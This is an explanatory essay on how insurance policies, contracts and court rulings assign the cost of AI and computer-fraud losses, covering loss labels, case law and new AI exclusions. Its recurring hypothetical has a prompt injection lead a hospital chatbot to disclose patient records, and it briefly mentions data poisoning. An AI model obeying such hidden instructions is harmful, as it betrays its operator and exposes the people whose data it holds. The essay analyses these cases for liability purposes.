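# How failure taxonomies decide who pays when an AI model misbehaves

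## How can the name given to a failure decide who pays?

An incident taxonomy sorts the failures of artificial intelligence (AI) systems into categories by cause, harm, or both. Researchers use these categories to count and study failures. Insurers, judges and the lawyers who draft commercial contracts also sort failures, mostly with terms older than AI, and their choices affect who pays. Insurance covers some kinds of event and not others. Product liability law holds the manufacturer of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes. A contract between two firms may make one pay for an outage and the other for a data leak. A single AI failure often fits several of these terms, so the parties have good reason to dispute which one applies.

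Those parties usually include a developer (the firm that makes the model), a deployer (the firm that puts it into service) and a user (the person who uses it). At least one of them will have an insurer. There may be an attacker, and there is normally a victim, who may not be any of the other parties.

An example in *AI Advancements Are Reshaping Cyber Insurance Coverage*, an article on the website of the cyber insurance firm Coalition, shows how much can depend on the name given to a failure. A hospital sets up a customer service chatbot that searches its internal databases. An outsider sends the chatbot a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a model's input that it follows as if they came from its operator, and the chatbot discloses patients' records. Coalition calls this a "security failure" and expects the hospital to need forensic investigators, lawyers and notices to patients.

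Suppose the bill comes to $3m. The hospital's cyber policy has a limit of $5m, the most the insurer will pay, and a retention of $250,000, the part of any loss the hospital bears itself. A sublimit caps the insurer's payment for "AI events" at $500,000.

| Name for the event | Calculation | Insurer pays | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security failure | $3m − $250,000 = $2.75m, within the $5m limit | $2.75m | $0.25m |
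| AI event | The same $2.75m, cut to the $500,000 sublimit | $0.5m | $2.5m |
| Neither | The policy does not apply | $0 | $3m |

Nothing about the incident changes from row to row, yet moving from "security failure" to "AI event" costs the hospital $2.25m. (The calculation takes the retention off the loss before it applies the sublimit. An insurer whose wording took it off the sublimit instead would pay only $250,000.)

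The figures are hypothetical but plausible. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a firm with $5m of cyber cover might collect $500,000 on an AI claim. Life Insurance International, relaying a Financial Times report, describes wording from the insurer QBE under which a $5m cyber policy would pay about $250,000 if criminals hijacked a company's language model to avoid usage charges. Other insurers make no such distinction. The cyber policy that Coalition (2026) arranged for the town council of Barton-upon-Humber, in England, includes prompt injection in its definition of "security failure" and sets no separate limit for it, so the table's first two rows would merge.

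The bottom row depends on the trigger, the event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. Cyber policies typically require a security incident or a personal data breach, the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, and a chatbot's wrong answer is usually neither. An insurer might argue that nobody broke into the hospital's systems, because the chatbot had permission to read the records and the outsider only typed to it. It is hard to say whether that counts as unauthorized access, but for a leak of patient records, zero is the least likely of the three results. Coalition's policy for the council covers claims over a "data breach" separately from claims over a "security failure". In its guide *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, the insurer Chubb expects cyber insurance to be the main source of payment when a prompt injection makes a chatbot disclose customer data. If the hidden instructions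 had made the chatbot quote wrong prices without leaking anything, the hospital could not have used its easiest argument, that there was a data breach.

### Five labels

Five words do most of the sorting. "Breach" here means a breach of data protection, not a breach of contract.

| Label | Meaning | Likely payer | How it would sound in the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Disclosure of, or access to, protected data without authority | The deployer, then its cyber insurer above the retention | The hospital let a stranger read patients' records |
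| Defect | A shortcoming in a product's design, making or warnings for which its maker is liable | The developer, or the developer's liability insurer | The developer sold a model that cannot tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's |
| Malfunction | A system fails to do what it should, with no attacker involved and no specific defect yet shown | The deployer, often without insurance; the victim, if nobody owes compensation | The chatbot answered a request it should have refused |
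| Misuse | Use outside the purpose or rules set for a system | The user, or a deployer that broke the developer's rules | The hospital connected the chatbot to records that the developer's terms put off limits |
| Attack | A deliberate act by an adversary to make a system fail or give something up | The attacker in law; in practice the deployer and its insurer | An outsider planted the instructions |

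Only "malfunction" conflicts with the facts, because it means there was no attack, and even that label would look right until someone found the hidden instructions. The other four labels could all be true at once. The payers in the table are starting points, since insurance, contracts and the difficulty of collecting money can each shift the cost to someone else. For example, an attacker owes the hospital for the entire loss but can rarely be made to pay.

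### The lines of insurance

Businesses buy insurance in separate lines, and four matter most here. General liability covers claims that the business injured someone or damaged property. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that, for an AI developer, this might mean a claim over an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) that the developer built into a physical product. Cyber insurance covers security incidents and data breaches, including the insured's own cleanup costs. Technology errors and omissions (tech E&O) insurance, as the law firm Buchalter (2026) describes it, covers claims over mistakes in technology services, or over a technology product that fails to perform as intended. Crime insurance covers money lost to theft and fraud, such as a payment a clerk makes on a forged instruction.

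These lines overlap and leave gaps. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that one AI loss can be described as a cyber incident, a technology error, a professional mistake or a crime, and that each description leads to a different policy. Chubb says many disputes arise because nobody is sure which policy is primary, meaning which insurer pays first. For the hospital's leak, Chubb lists tech E&O as the second policy to check. But tech E&O fits the developer better than the hospital, because in the Barton form it applies only to technology that the insured supplies to others for a fee under a written contract.

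Claims for physical injury may not fit clearly under any of these policies. If the hidden instructions had made the chatbot recommend a dangerous dose, the hospital could expect little from a cyber policy like the council's, which excludes physical injury. Buchalter says tech E&O policies typically exclude it too. General liability covers injury but normally excludes professional services, and advice about a dose may count as one. The hospital would probably turn to its malpractice cover, but that insurer could argue that no clinician had given any advice. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, raised the question of whether bodily injury belongs under general liability or cyber cover, and said that where such claims fit "is still kind of being figured out".

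### What a label does to a claim

The name given to a failure can meet a trigger, bring the failure under an exclusion, support a legal defence or shift the burden of proof. It often does more than one of these, and the effect does not always favour the party that chose the name.

General liability cover usually requires an "occurrence", which standard American forms define as an accident. A deliberate intrusion may still qualify, because many courts ask whether the insured expected or intended the harm, and the hospital plainly did not. Cyber policies use their own terms, such as "security failure" and "event". Under either kind of policy, the parties must also decide how many events there were. Suppose the outsider extracted the records in twelve conversations, each of which cost the hospital $250,000. If the twelve make one event, the hospital bears one retention and the insurer pays $2.75m.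 If each is an event with its own retention, the insurer pays nothing, because no single loss exceeds the retention. The Barton policy limits this effect by capping the total of all retentions at £2,500, against £1,000 for most single events.

Counting more events can also help the insured, who may then have more policy limits to draw on. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. They suggest that AI policies specify in advance how to count losses, for instance whether similar false outputs from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

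Calling a failure an "attack" can help a claimant meet a policy's trigger but also bring the claim under an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss the policy would otherwise cover. Coalition's policy covers security failures but excludes, among other things, a state's cyber operation that does major harm to another state's essential services. If the outsider who tricked the chatbot worked for a government, and the hospital was one of hundreds that government crippled that week, the insurer could argue that this exclusion applies, which it could not do if the outsider were an ordinary thief.

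The word "defect" can also help a deployer in one claim and hurt it in another. The council's policy pays for some losses from a "systems failure", an unplanned breakdown not caused by a security failure, but the definition excludes any "design failure or manufacturing defect in third party computer software". If the chatbot crashes and takes the booking system down with it, a deployer that blames a design flaw in the developer's model strengthens its case against the developer but weakens its own insurance claim.

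In a lawsuit, the label may serve as a defence. A developer accused of supplying a defective model can argue that the hospital misused it or that the attacker was the true cause of the harm. If either argument succeeds, the hospital bears more of the loss, or the patients do if the hospital has a good defence of its own.

Where a word appears in the policy can also matter a good deal, because it can affect who has to prove what. As a general rule, the policyholder must show that the loss meets the trigger, and the insurer must show that an exclusion applies. The war clause in Coalition's policy expressly keeps the insurer's burden in place when the parties dispute whether a state was behind an operation. The limit on design defects, however, is in the definition of "systems failure", not in the list of exclusions, so an insurer could argue that the policyholder has to disprove a defect.

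Who has the burden of proof may decide an AI claim, because the evidence is often missing. Trout and colleagues report that without proper technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from the underlying model or from the deployer's configuration of it. An insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model may therefore be unable to prove one. They conclude that such exclusions merely move the uncertainty from the policy into the claims process. A hospital with no logs would fare better under an exclusion, which the insurer must prove applies, than under a definition of covered failures, which the hospital must prove it meets.

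### The duty to defend, and the rule about ambiguity

Liability insurers usually have a duty to defend, which means they must provide or pay for lawyers when someone sues the insured. In the United States this duty is broader than the duty to pay damages, because courts tend to judge it by what the claimant alleges and to resolve doubts in the insured's favour. A patient's lawyer may therefore be the first person to choose a label that counts, and can plead a failure to protect data, a defective product, or both. The cost of the defence can matter as much as the damages. Under the Barton form, legal costs use up the limit, and the insurer may withdraw once the limit is gone. A hospital held to a $500,000 sublimit on those terms could spend all of it on lawyers before any patient was paid.

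Under the rule of *contra proferentem*, when a clause has two reasonable meanings, a court may adopt the one less favourable to the party that drafted it, which in insurance is nearly always the insurer. If the hospital's policy never defined "AI event", the hospital would argue that the theft of records through a chatbot is a security failure in any ordinary sense of the words, and that the insurer should bear the consequences of its own vague wording. This is a good argument, but the rule helps only when real doubt remains after an ordinary reading, so it would not help against a sublimit that named prompt injection. Courts are also often slower to apply the rule for a large buyer whose broker negotiated the text.

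### Cause, fault and the promise to pay

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from using one word to answer three questions: what caused the event, who was at fault, and who has agreed to pay.

The hospital's leak happened because an outsider wrote the instructions, the model followed them, and the hospital had given the model access to the records. Engineers can establish these facts without blaming anyone, although how to describe the AI's role is open to argument. Leung and colleagues ask whether AI is the cause of such a loss, the tool someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or just part of the background. Fault depends on what each party should have done. The outsider acted deliberately, the hospital may have been careless with access, and the developer may have failed to warn of a known weakness. Who has agreed to pay depends on documents signed before the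 leak, which can ignore fault altogether. The cyber insurer may owe $2.75m despite having done nothing wrong. If the developer's contract with the hospital limits its liability, the developer may owe little even if it did a great deal wrong.

Whether the policy covers a failure and who is at fault for it are separate questions, and the difference is clearest after the insurer has paid. The insurer then takes over the hospital's rights against anyone else responsible, a step called subrogation, and may sue in the hospital's name. It can accept that the event was a security failure and still argue, without contradicting itself, that the developer's model was defective. However, the Barton form lets a policyholder give up those rights in a written contract made before the incident. If the hospital did so when it signed the developer's terms, the insurer can pursue only the outsider.

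## How have courts read ambiguous words in earlier computer losses?

For more than a decade, judges have been applying insurance wording to computer losses when it was written with other losses in mind. Their rulings are the closest guide to how a court would treat a claim like the hospital's. Disputes over crime policies have mostly concerned the word "directly", while those over general liability policies have mostly concerned "publication" and those over property policies "hostile".

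Most of the rulings come from the US federal courts of appeals, called circuits, each of which hears appeals from a group of states. State law governs insurance contracts, so when a state's highest court hasn't ruled on a question, a federal court has to predict how that court would rule. The rulings therefore disagree partly because the laws of Texas, Michigan, New York and Georgia differ, although the policy wording was often almost identical.

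### "Computer fraud"

Many crime policies cover money that leaves the insured's premises or its bank if the loss results "directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". Courts have disagreed about what counts as using a computer, when that use fraudulently causes a transfer, and when a loss results directly from it.

In March 2013 a caller claiming to work for Petrofac, a supplier of the oil producer Apache, asked an Apache employee in Scotland to send Petrofac's payments to a new bank account. The employee asked for the request on letterhead. A week later a signed letter arrived, attached to an email from an address that added three letters to Petrofac's real one. An Apache employee called the number on the letterhead and reached the criminals, and a colleague approved the change. Apache paid out about $7m, recovered much of it, and claimed a loss of about $2.4m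 before its $1m deductible.

In *Apache Corporation v. Great American Insurance Company* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, applying Texas law, reversed a trial judgment for Apache. The judges held that the email was "merely incidental" to a payment that Apache had authorized. Apache would have caught the fraud if it had called a number already in its files, and it sent the money because it owed Petrofac on genuine invoices. The judges also worried that, because hardly any fraud now happens without an email or some other computer message, Apache's reading would make a computer fraud clause cover fraud in general.

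The insurers' best argument in these cases, and a good one, is that if almost every fraud counts as computer fraud, the word "computer" no longer limits coverage, and an insurer that priced its policy for one kind of crime ends up paying for almost all fraud. Great American went further, arguing that the clause covered only hacking and other unauthorized use of a computer. The Fifth Circuit ruled for the insurer without saying whether it agreed with that reading.

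Two years later the Sixth Circuit considered nearly the same fraud under Michigan law and made the insurer pay. American Tooling, which makes dies for the car industry, received emails that seemed to come from its Chinese supplier. The impostor changed the account for payment several times, blaming first an audit and then new provincial bank rules. The supplier had changed its bank details before, and American Tooling had no procedure for checking such changes. Its treasurer typed the new details into the bank's website, a colleague approved the payments, and the company lost about $834,000.

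In *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018), the insurer, Travelers, argued that American Tooling had suffered no direct loss because it owed the money to its supplier anyway. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that if Casey snatches five dollars that Alex is handing to Blair to repay a debt, Alex has still lost the money. This example also weakens the Fifth Circuit's point that Apache was only paying its bills. Travelers also argued that the fraud had to make a computer do something. The Sixth Circuit found no such requirement in the policy's definition of computer fraud, and noted that another insurer had defined the term narrowly, as Travelers could have done if it had wanted to cover only hacking.

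Apache lost its claim even though it had tried to verify the request, while American Tooling won without making any check. A policyholder's care does not affect whether a loss meets the wording of a trigger, unless a court finds that a botched check broke the chain of causation.

Medidata, which makes software for clinical trials, had a policy that covered a fraudulent "entry of Data into" a computer system or a change to the data there. Fraudsters sent its staff emails with code that made a senior officer appear to be the sender, and the staff wired $4.8m the same day. Its insurer, Chubb's subsidiary Federal Insurance, argued that the clause applied only to hacking, and Medidata conceded that nobody had hacked it. In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit held that disguising the sender was itself a fraudulent entry of data, and affirmed an award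 of $5.8m including interest.

Federal relied on an earlier New York case in which fraudsters had billed a health insurer for services that nobody had provided. New York's highest court had denied coverage because the computers merely processed false claims. The Second Circuit thought Medidata's case was different because the code had tampered with how the email system identified senders. The distinction is narrow, since in both frauds a computer accepted false statements as sent. A lawyer in Insurance Journal's *Impact of Court Ruling Chubb Unit's Crime Policy Covers 'Spoofed' Wire Transfer* (2018) called the ruling an "aberration" that rested on atypical wording.

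The dispute closest to a manipulated chatbot involved an automated phone line. InComm sold "chits", prepaid vouchers that customers bought in shops and loaded onto debit cards by calling the line. Between November 2013 and May 2014, fraudsters exploited a flaw in the line's software. If two callers redeemed the same chit at the same moment, one call moved the money to the card and the other reset the chit to unused. The fraudsters redeemed 1,988 chits 25,553 times. InComm lost $11.4m, of which $10.7m was in dispute.

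The trial judge decided that the callers had used telephones, which are not computers. In *Interactive Communications International, Inc. v. Great American Insurance Co* (2018) the Eleventh Circuit, applying Georgia law, disagreed. The callers had used their phones to operate the eight computers that answered them, and it made no difference whether they knew it. But InComm still lost, because of "directly". For these judges a loss results directly from something only if it follows "straightaway, immediately, and without any intervention or interruption". They counted four steps:

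1. The fraudster redeems the chit twice, and the card gains spending power.
2. InComm sends matching money to the bank that issued the card.
3. The cardholder buys something.
4. The bank pays the shop out of InComm's money.

InComm argued that it lost the money at the second step, but the judges placed the loss at the fourth because InComm had once frozen and kept $1.9m that was already at the bank. Days or even years could pass between the fraud and the final payment. The result depended partly on how InComm argued its case. A thief might have spent the credit before InComm sent the bank any money, which would have shortened the chain of events, but InComm never relied on that possibility and the court did not address it.

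The callers made requests that anyone could make, and InComm's badly written software approved them, so nobody had to break into the system. If a firm's chatbot gave away money in the same way, the firm could cite the ruling to show that the outsider had "used" its computer. Its insurer could cite the same ruling against coverage if the money passed through other hands before the firm could no longer recover it.

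The last of the five cases is about ransomware, malicious code that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In November 2017 a ransomware attack shut down the computers of G&G Oil, an Indiana company. After consulting the FBI, G&G paid four bitcoins, then worth nearly $35,000. Its insurer, Continental Western, argued that G&G had paid voluntarily and that the hacker had committed theft, not fraud. The trial judge agreed, comparing the hacker to a burglar who climbs through a window. Continental could also point out that G&G had turned down cover for hacking and viruses in another part of the same policy.

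In *G&G Oil Co. of Indiana, Inc. v. Continental Western Insurance Co.* (2021), the Indiana Supreme Court read each part of the policy separately, so G&G's refusal of hacking coverage under one part did not rule out a claim under another. The court defined "fraudulently cause a transfer" as "to obtain by trick". A hacker who tricked an employee with a fake email would meet that definition, but one who entered an unprotected server would not. Neither side had proved how this hacker got in, so the court sent the case back. It agreed with G&G that the loss resulted "directly" from the use of a computer, because the company paid the ransom under duress, with its business at a standstill.

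| Insured | Sum | Role of the computer | Did the loss follow directly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache | About $2.4m before deductible | Delivered one false email | No: staff checks and real invoices came between | Insurer won |
| Medidata | $4.8m | Code disguised the sender of emails | Yes: the emails set off events the same day | Insured won |
| American Tooling | About $834,000 | Delivered false emails | Yes: the money left as soon as staff acted | Insured won |
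| InComm | $10.7m | Software granted duplicate redemptions | No: three more steps followed | Insurer won |
| G&G Oil | Nearly $35,000 | Malware locked the company out | Yes: payment under duress | Sent back, to decide whether there was a trick |

An engineer sorting these incidents by technique would have classed InComm and G&G Oil as computer attacks, and Apache and American Tooling as ordinary confidence tricks. The courts' rulings did not follow that division. The judges asked what caused the loss, and their answers depended on how finely they divided the events leading to it. At both Apache and American Tooling, staff reviewed and approved the payments. The Fifth Circuit treated the approvals in Apache as separate causes, while the Sixth Circuit treated those in American Tooling as induced by the fraud and therefore part of the same event. If an AI agent paid a forged invoice without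 anyone approving it, the insurer would have fewer steps to cite as separate causes.

Courts split the same way over an exclusion. Travelers' policy excluded losses from data entered by "a natural person having the authority" to use the insured's computers. The Sixth Circuit held that the exclusion did not apply because the treasurer's typing gave the computer instructions, which the policy's definition of "Electronic Data" left out. Locke Lord's *Testing the Limits* (2018) describes another appeal from the same year in which identical wording defeated a claim over a false email from a vendor. An AI agent is not a natural person, so a policy that kept this wording might exclude losses from a clerk's mistake but not from an AI agent's.

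Each court believed that it was giving the words their ordinary meaning, and the rule that doubt favours the policyholder mattered less than policyholders might hope. The Sixth Circuit applied it mainly to the exclusions, and the Indiana court found its clause unambiguous. Few of the rulings are binding precedent. Apache and InComm are unpublished opinions, and Medidata is a summary order, which has no force as precedent. Travelers had some reason to complain of inconsistency when it asked the Sixth Circuit to rehear American Tooling. Its petition (Travelers, 2018) objected that the judges had left it unclear whether the looser test of "proximate" cause, borrowed from injury law, now applied to crime policies. The court had avoided the question by finding the loss direct under either test.

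### "Publication"

Most general liability policies also cover "personal and advertising injury", which includes "oral or written publication" of material that violates a person's right of privacy. Once companies began losing customers' data to hackers, they claimed that a data breach was such a publication. If it was, the courts had to decide who had published the data.

In April 2011 hackers broke into Sony's PlayStation network and exposed the personal information of tens of millions of users. More than fifty class actions followed, and press estimates put the losses as high as $2bn. Zurich, one of Sony's insurers, asked a New York trial court to rule that it did not have to defend Sony against the suits. According to Insurance Journal (2014), Justice Jeffrey Oing accepted that opening up the secured data was a publication. But he read the policy as covering only publication by the policyholder,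 and it was the hackers who had opened up the data, despite Sony's efforts to secure it.

*Sony, Zurich Settle Data Breach Coverage Battle* (Sistrunk, 2015) reports that Sony appealed, but the companies settled two months after a New York appeals panel heard the case. So the decision, which insurers cite widely, is one trial judge's ruling from the bench.

Portal Healthcare kept medical records for a hospital, and its server left them open on the internet without a password for more than four months. No hacker was involved. Anyone who searched for a patient's name could click on the first result and read the file. Patients sued, and Portal sought coverage from Travelers. Insurance Law Alert's *Fourth Circuit Rules That Insurer Must Defend Class Action Suit* (2016) quotes the policies as covering the "electronic publication" of material that gave "unreasonable publicity" to a person's private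 life. Travelers argued that Portal had not meant to publish anything and that no stranger was known to have read the records.

In *Travelers Indem. Co. v. Portal Healthcare Solutions LLC*, the trial judge in the Eastern District of Virginia held that placing the records before the public counted as publication. He observed that a book on a shop's shelf is published before any customer opens it. The Fourth Circuit affirmed in 2016 and largely adopted his reasoning, so Travelers had to pay for Portal's defence. The judge tested that duty by the "eight corners" rule, which compares the four corners of the complaint with the four corners of the policy.

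Sony and Portal can be reconciled, since Portal itself put the records online. *Landry's v. Insurance Company of the State of Pennsylvania* (2021) is harder to reconcile with Sony. Hackers took card details from 14 locations of Landry's, a Texas restaurant and hotel group, over about 18 months. Visa and Mastercard charged the losses to Paymentech, the JPMorgan Chase business that processed Landry's card payments, and Paymentech sued Landry's for $20m under their contract. *Landry's Tells 5th Circ. $20M Data Hack Was A 'Publication'* (Buehler, 2021) reports that the insurer argued at the hearing that publishing requires an intention to make information public. Landry's argued that passing data from one party to another was enough.

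The Fifth Circuit ordered the insurer to defend Landry's. The policy covered publication "in any manner", which the judges read as including every definition of "publication", "even the very broadest ones" (quoted in 600 Camp's *Data Breach, Covered*, 2021). They found that Paymentech's complaint alleged two publications, first when Landry's exposed the card data to the hackers and again when the hackers exposed it by using it to buy things. The insurer also objected that Paymentech was suing over a contract and had no privacy of its own to lose. The court answered that the policy covered injuries *arising out of* privacy violations, so the claimant did not have to be the person whose privacy was violated.

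Insurers had reason to be annoyed by the Landry's ruling, since most people would not say that a shop robbed by thieves had published its customers' card numbers. Joshua Mooney, a lawyer for insurers, called the opinion "an exercise in gymnastics" in Law360's *Policyholders' Hack Coverage Hopes Surge With Landry's Win* (2021), and an insurers' trade association backed a request for a rehearing. The same court had read Apache's crime policy narrowly five years before it read Landry's liability policy widely, and it applied the same state's law in both cases. The wording explains much of the difference. "Directly" narrows the clause in Apache's policy, while "in any manner" and "arising out of" widen the coverage in Landry's. The Landry's ruling also concerned only the duty to defend.

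On any of these readings, the hospital with the chatbot would have a better argument than Sony had. The outsider asked for the records, but the hospital's own system disclosed them, and after Portal an insurer could not easily avoid paying by arguing that the disclosure was unintended.

### "Hostile or warlike action"

On 27 June 2017 malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program into companies around the world. It disabled about 40,000 computers at the drug maker Merck, which put its loss at $1.4bn. Merck had "all risks" property insurance, which covered any damage the policies did not exclude, including damage to data and software. The American and British governments blamed Russia's armed forces for the attack, and Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its forces or its agents.

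The insurers' argument in *Merck v. ACE* was stronger than its defeat suggests. The clause said "hostile or warlike", so "hostile" ought to cover something that "warlike" does not. In this case the insurers were the ones relying on the ordinary meaning of "hostile", which dictionaries define as antagonistic or showing ill will. Code that a state's military releases to wreck another country's computers easily fits that definition. The clause also applied in peacetime.

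The New Jersey appeal court ruled for Merck in May 2023. Because "hostile" appeared alongside armies, navies and air forces, the judges held that the exclusion required military action. An attack on an ordinary company through accounting software did not qualify, whoever had launched it. They drew on the history of the clause, including a 1974 case in which a war exclusion did not apply to hijackers who had blown up an airliner in Cairo. The trial judge had also found that insurers knew states were mounting cyberattacks but had left the old wording unchanged. About $700m of Merck's cover was still in dispute on appeal. The state's supreme court agreed to hear the case, but the parties settled in January 2024, before it ruled.

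By then Lloyd's of London, a market where many insurers share large risks, had replaced the old wording in cyber policies. Its trade body published four model clauses in November 2021, and Lloyd's required its insurers to exclude the worst state-backed attacks from policies starting on or after 31 March 2023. Under the new clauses, cover depends on whether a state was behind an attack and how badly it damaged another state's ability to function or defend itself, rather than on whether the attack resembled war. The strictest clause excludes every "cyber operation" by a state. The most generous still covers an insured whose computers were outside the country that suffered, which would probably have helped Merck, a bystander in New Jersey.

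These clauses moved the dispute to attribution, the question of who carried out an attack. Under the 2021 versions, the first source of attribution was the government of the country where the affected computers were. Until that government attributed the attack, the insurer could rely on its own reasonable inference. Buyers and brokers disliked giving the insurer that role, and the trade body later offered versions with no attribution rule, under which the insurer must prove its case in the usual way.

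### Silent cyber and the redrafting of policies

Almost none of these companies was claiming on a cyber policy. Barnes & Thornburg's *Policyholders Hit With Ransomware Strike Insurance Coverage Oil in Indiana* (2021) uses the industry term "silent cyber" for cyberattack losses that fall under policies not sold as cyber insurance. A property insurer could owe money for a cyberattack even if it had never priced that risk, and a policyholder could not know what its policy covered until a court ruled.

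Insurers responded by rewriting their policies, usually before the courts had ruled. According to Mondaq's *Apache Corporation Fifth Circuit Holds That Commercial Crime Policy's Computer Fraud Coverage*, insurers had widely introduced separate cover for "social engineering fraud", meaning payments that staff are tricked into making, before Apache's appeal was decided. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, began revising the publication wording in 2013, a year before the Sony ruling, and its data breach exclusion appeared in policies from May 2014. In 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to state plainly in their policies whether they covered cyber losses, starting with property insurance.

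The fraud endorsements gave policyholders definite cover, but often with a much lower limit than the main crime cover. A company defrauded today as Apache was might have its claim accepted at once but collect only a fraction of its loss. For such frauds, the new category replaced the argument over "directly" with an argument over which heading applied. The hospital's $500,000 sublimit for "AI events" would lead to the same kind of argument.

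Old policy wording also stays in use after insurers introduce a replacement. Hackers were still inside Landry's systems in 2015, a year after the data breach exclusion became available, yet the policy the Fifth Circuit interpreted in 2021 evidently lacked it. Robert Cattanach, a lawyer at Dorsey & Whitney, suggested after the Sony ruling that insurers had been wary of litigating the older form because they might lose, and would now fight harder over it. Insurers have begun to add AI exclusions in much the same way, and judges will have only the older wording to apply to losses under policies without them.

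## How do insurance policies now classify AI losses?

Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI. If a chatbot libelled someone, or a design program got a load calculation wrong, the policyholder claimed under whichever policy covered libel or injury. Insurers call losses that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes "silent AI", by analogy with "silent cyber". Since late 2025 they have been adding explicit AI terms, often exclusions that apply to AI as a technology. A smaller group of insurers sells cover for particular AI failures, such as a model that invents facts or misses an agreed accuracy target. Because the exclusions are defined by technology and the new cover by type of failure, a business can lose protection under one policy and be unable to replace it with another.

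### The ISO forms

The law firm Cohen Seglias, in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, estimates that about 82% of American property and casualty policies are based on forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), so a change in ISO wording can spread quickly. In July 2025 ISO published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products and completed operations (goods a firm has sold and jobs it has finished) and excludes bodily injury and property damage.

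With CG 40 48 attached to its general liability policy, the hospital could still claim under that policy if its chatbot's advice injured a patient, subject to the usual exclusion for professional services. It could not claim if the chatbot disclosed the same patient's records. CG 40 47 would exclude both claims. The rulings that made insurers defend Portal and Landry's would not help the hospital, because they concerned what counts as a publication, and both forms exclude a publication that generative AI produced.

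*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", the American association of independent insurance agents, quotes the definition that all three forms share. The definition covers any "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and can produce "content or responses", such as text, images or code. A chatbot plainly fits, but the word "responses" makes other systems harder to classify. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective goods before anyone notices, turning one error into thousands of identical claims. The example shows why insurers fear AI, but a camera system that sorts good parts from bad may not be generative AI, so to apply the exclusion an insurer would have to argue that each "pass" is a response.

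The definition also doesn't specify who runs the model. In *What construction companies should know*, the insurance broker Gallagher warns that the exclusion may apply when a vendor or consultant, rather than the policyholder, used the AI.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley went further with an "Artificial Intelligence Exclusion (Absolute)" for three specialist lines covering claims against directors and officers, errors and omissions, and the management of employee benefit plans. The law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* (2026) quotes the exclusion's definition of AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The OECD, an intergovernmental body, defined AI for policymakers in almost the same words. A definition this broad suits a regulator who wants to omit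 nothing, but in an exclusion it would cover a spam filter or a credit score. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by lawyers who act for policyholders, notes in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* that a literal reading would include machine assistance that companies used long before generative AI.

Berkley excludes claims over the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", so a claim can be excluded even if the policyholder used no AI. The exclusion also applies to a company's statements about AI and to alleged violations of AI law. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), it also applies when a policyholder fails to identify content that someone else made with AI.

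Hamilton Insurance Group's exclusion applies only to generative AI, but it excludes claims "in any way involving" it. Its list of examples includes Bard, a name that Google dropped in 2024.

None of these exclusions uses any of the five labels. An insurer relying on CG 40 47 does not have to decide whether someone attacked the chatbot, the developer designed it badly or the customer misused it. The insurer therefore avoids the difficulty Trout and colleagues described of proving whether the underlying model or the deployer's configuration failed. It must still prove that the loss is connected to generative AI. The law firm Shumaker writes in *The New AI Coverage Fight* that businesses tend to think about the harm they suffered, while insurers may increasingly ask how it happened.

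### How widely insurers use the exclusions

Nobody has published a count of the policies that contain generative AI exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count of state filings by Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance. The company found 4,078 records of these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, against none in mid-2025, and 2,369 were in force. A record in force means that an insurer may use the form in that state, so an insurer that files in forty states could create forty records without attaching the form to a single policy. The figures therefore don't establish the claim in the headline of another Rosanes article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026; CGL is commercial general liability).

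Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and Berkley had all filed the ISO forms or their own versions by April. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites an analysis by Insuraviews, a firm that tracks filings, that found about 40% of generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies. These policies pay when a claim has used up the primary policy's limit, so a firm could have cover for the first million dollars of an AI claim and none above it. State regulators had rejected fewer than 1% of the filings. Their objections were usually that the exclusion was too broad or did not define generative AI properly.

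Big “I” also warns that insurers often file a form to keep it available, then apply it only to customers they consider risky. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. A founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells cover for the losses the forms exclude. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM, also expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will not use the forms because broad exclusions make their policies harder to sell.

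### Policies that cover AI by name

Cyber insurers have mostly added AI to categories they already used. Coalition's policy for the Barton council treats prompt injection as a kind of "security failure". In December 2025, Coalition also added cover for the cost of responding to deepfakes, according to Leung and colleagues. AXA XL added a generative AI endorsement to its cyber policy in October 2024. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) describes the endorsement as designed for firms that build their own models. It covers data poisoning (planting bad data so that a model later misbehaves), infringement of usage rights, and violations of the EU's AI Act. The cyber policy's exclusions still apply.

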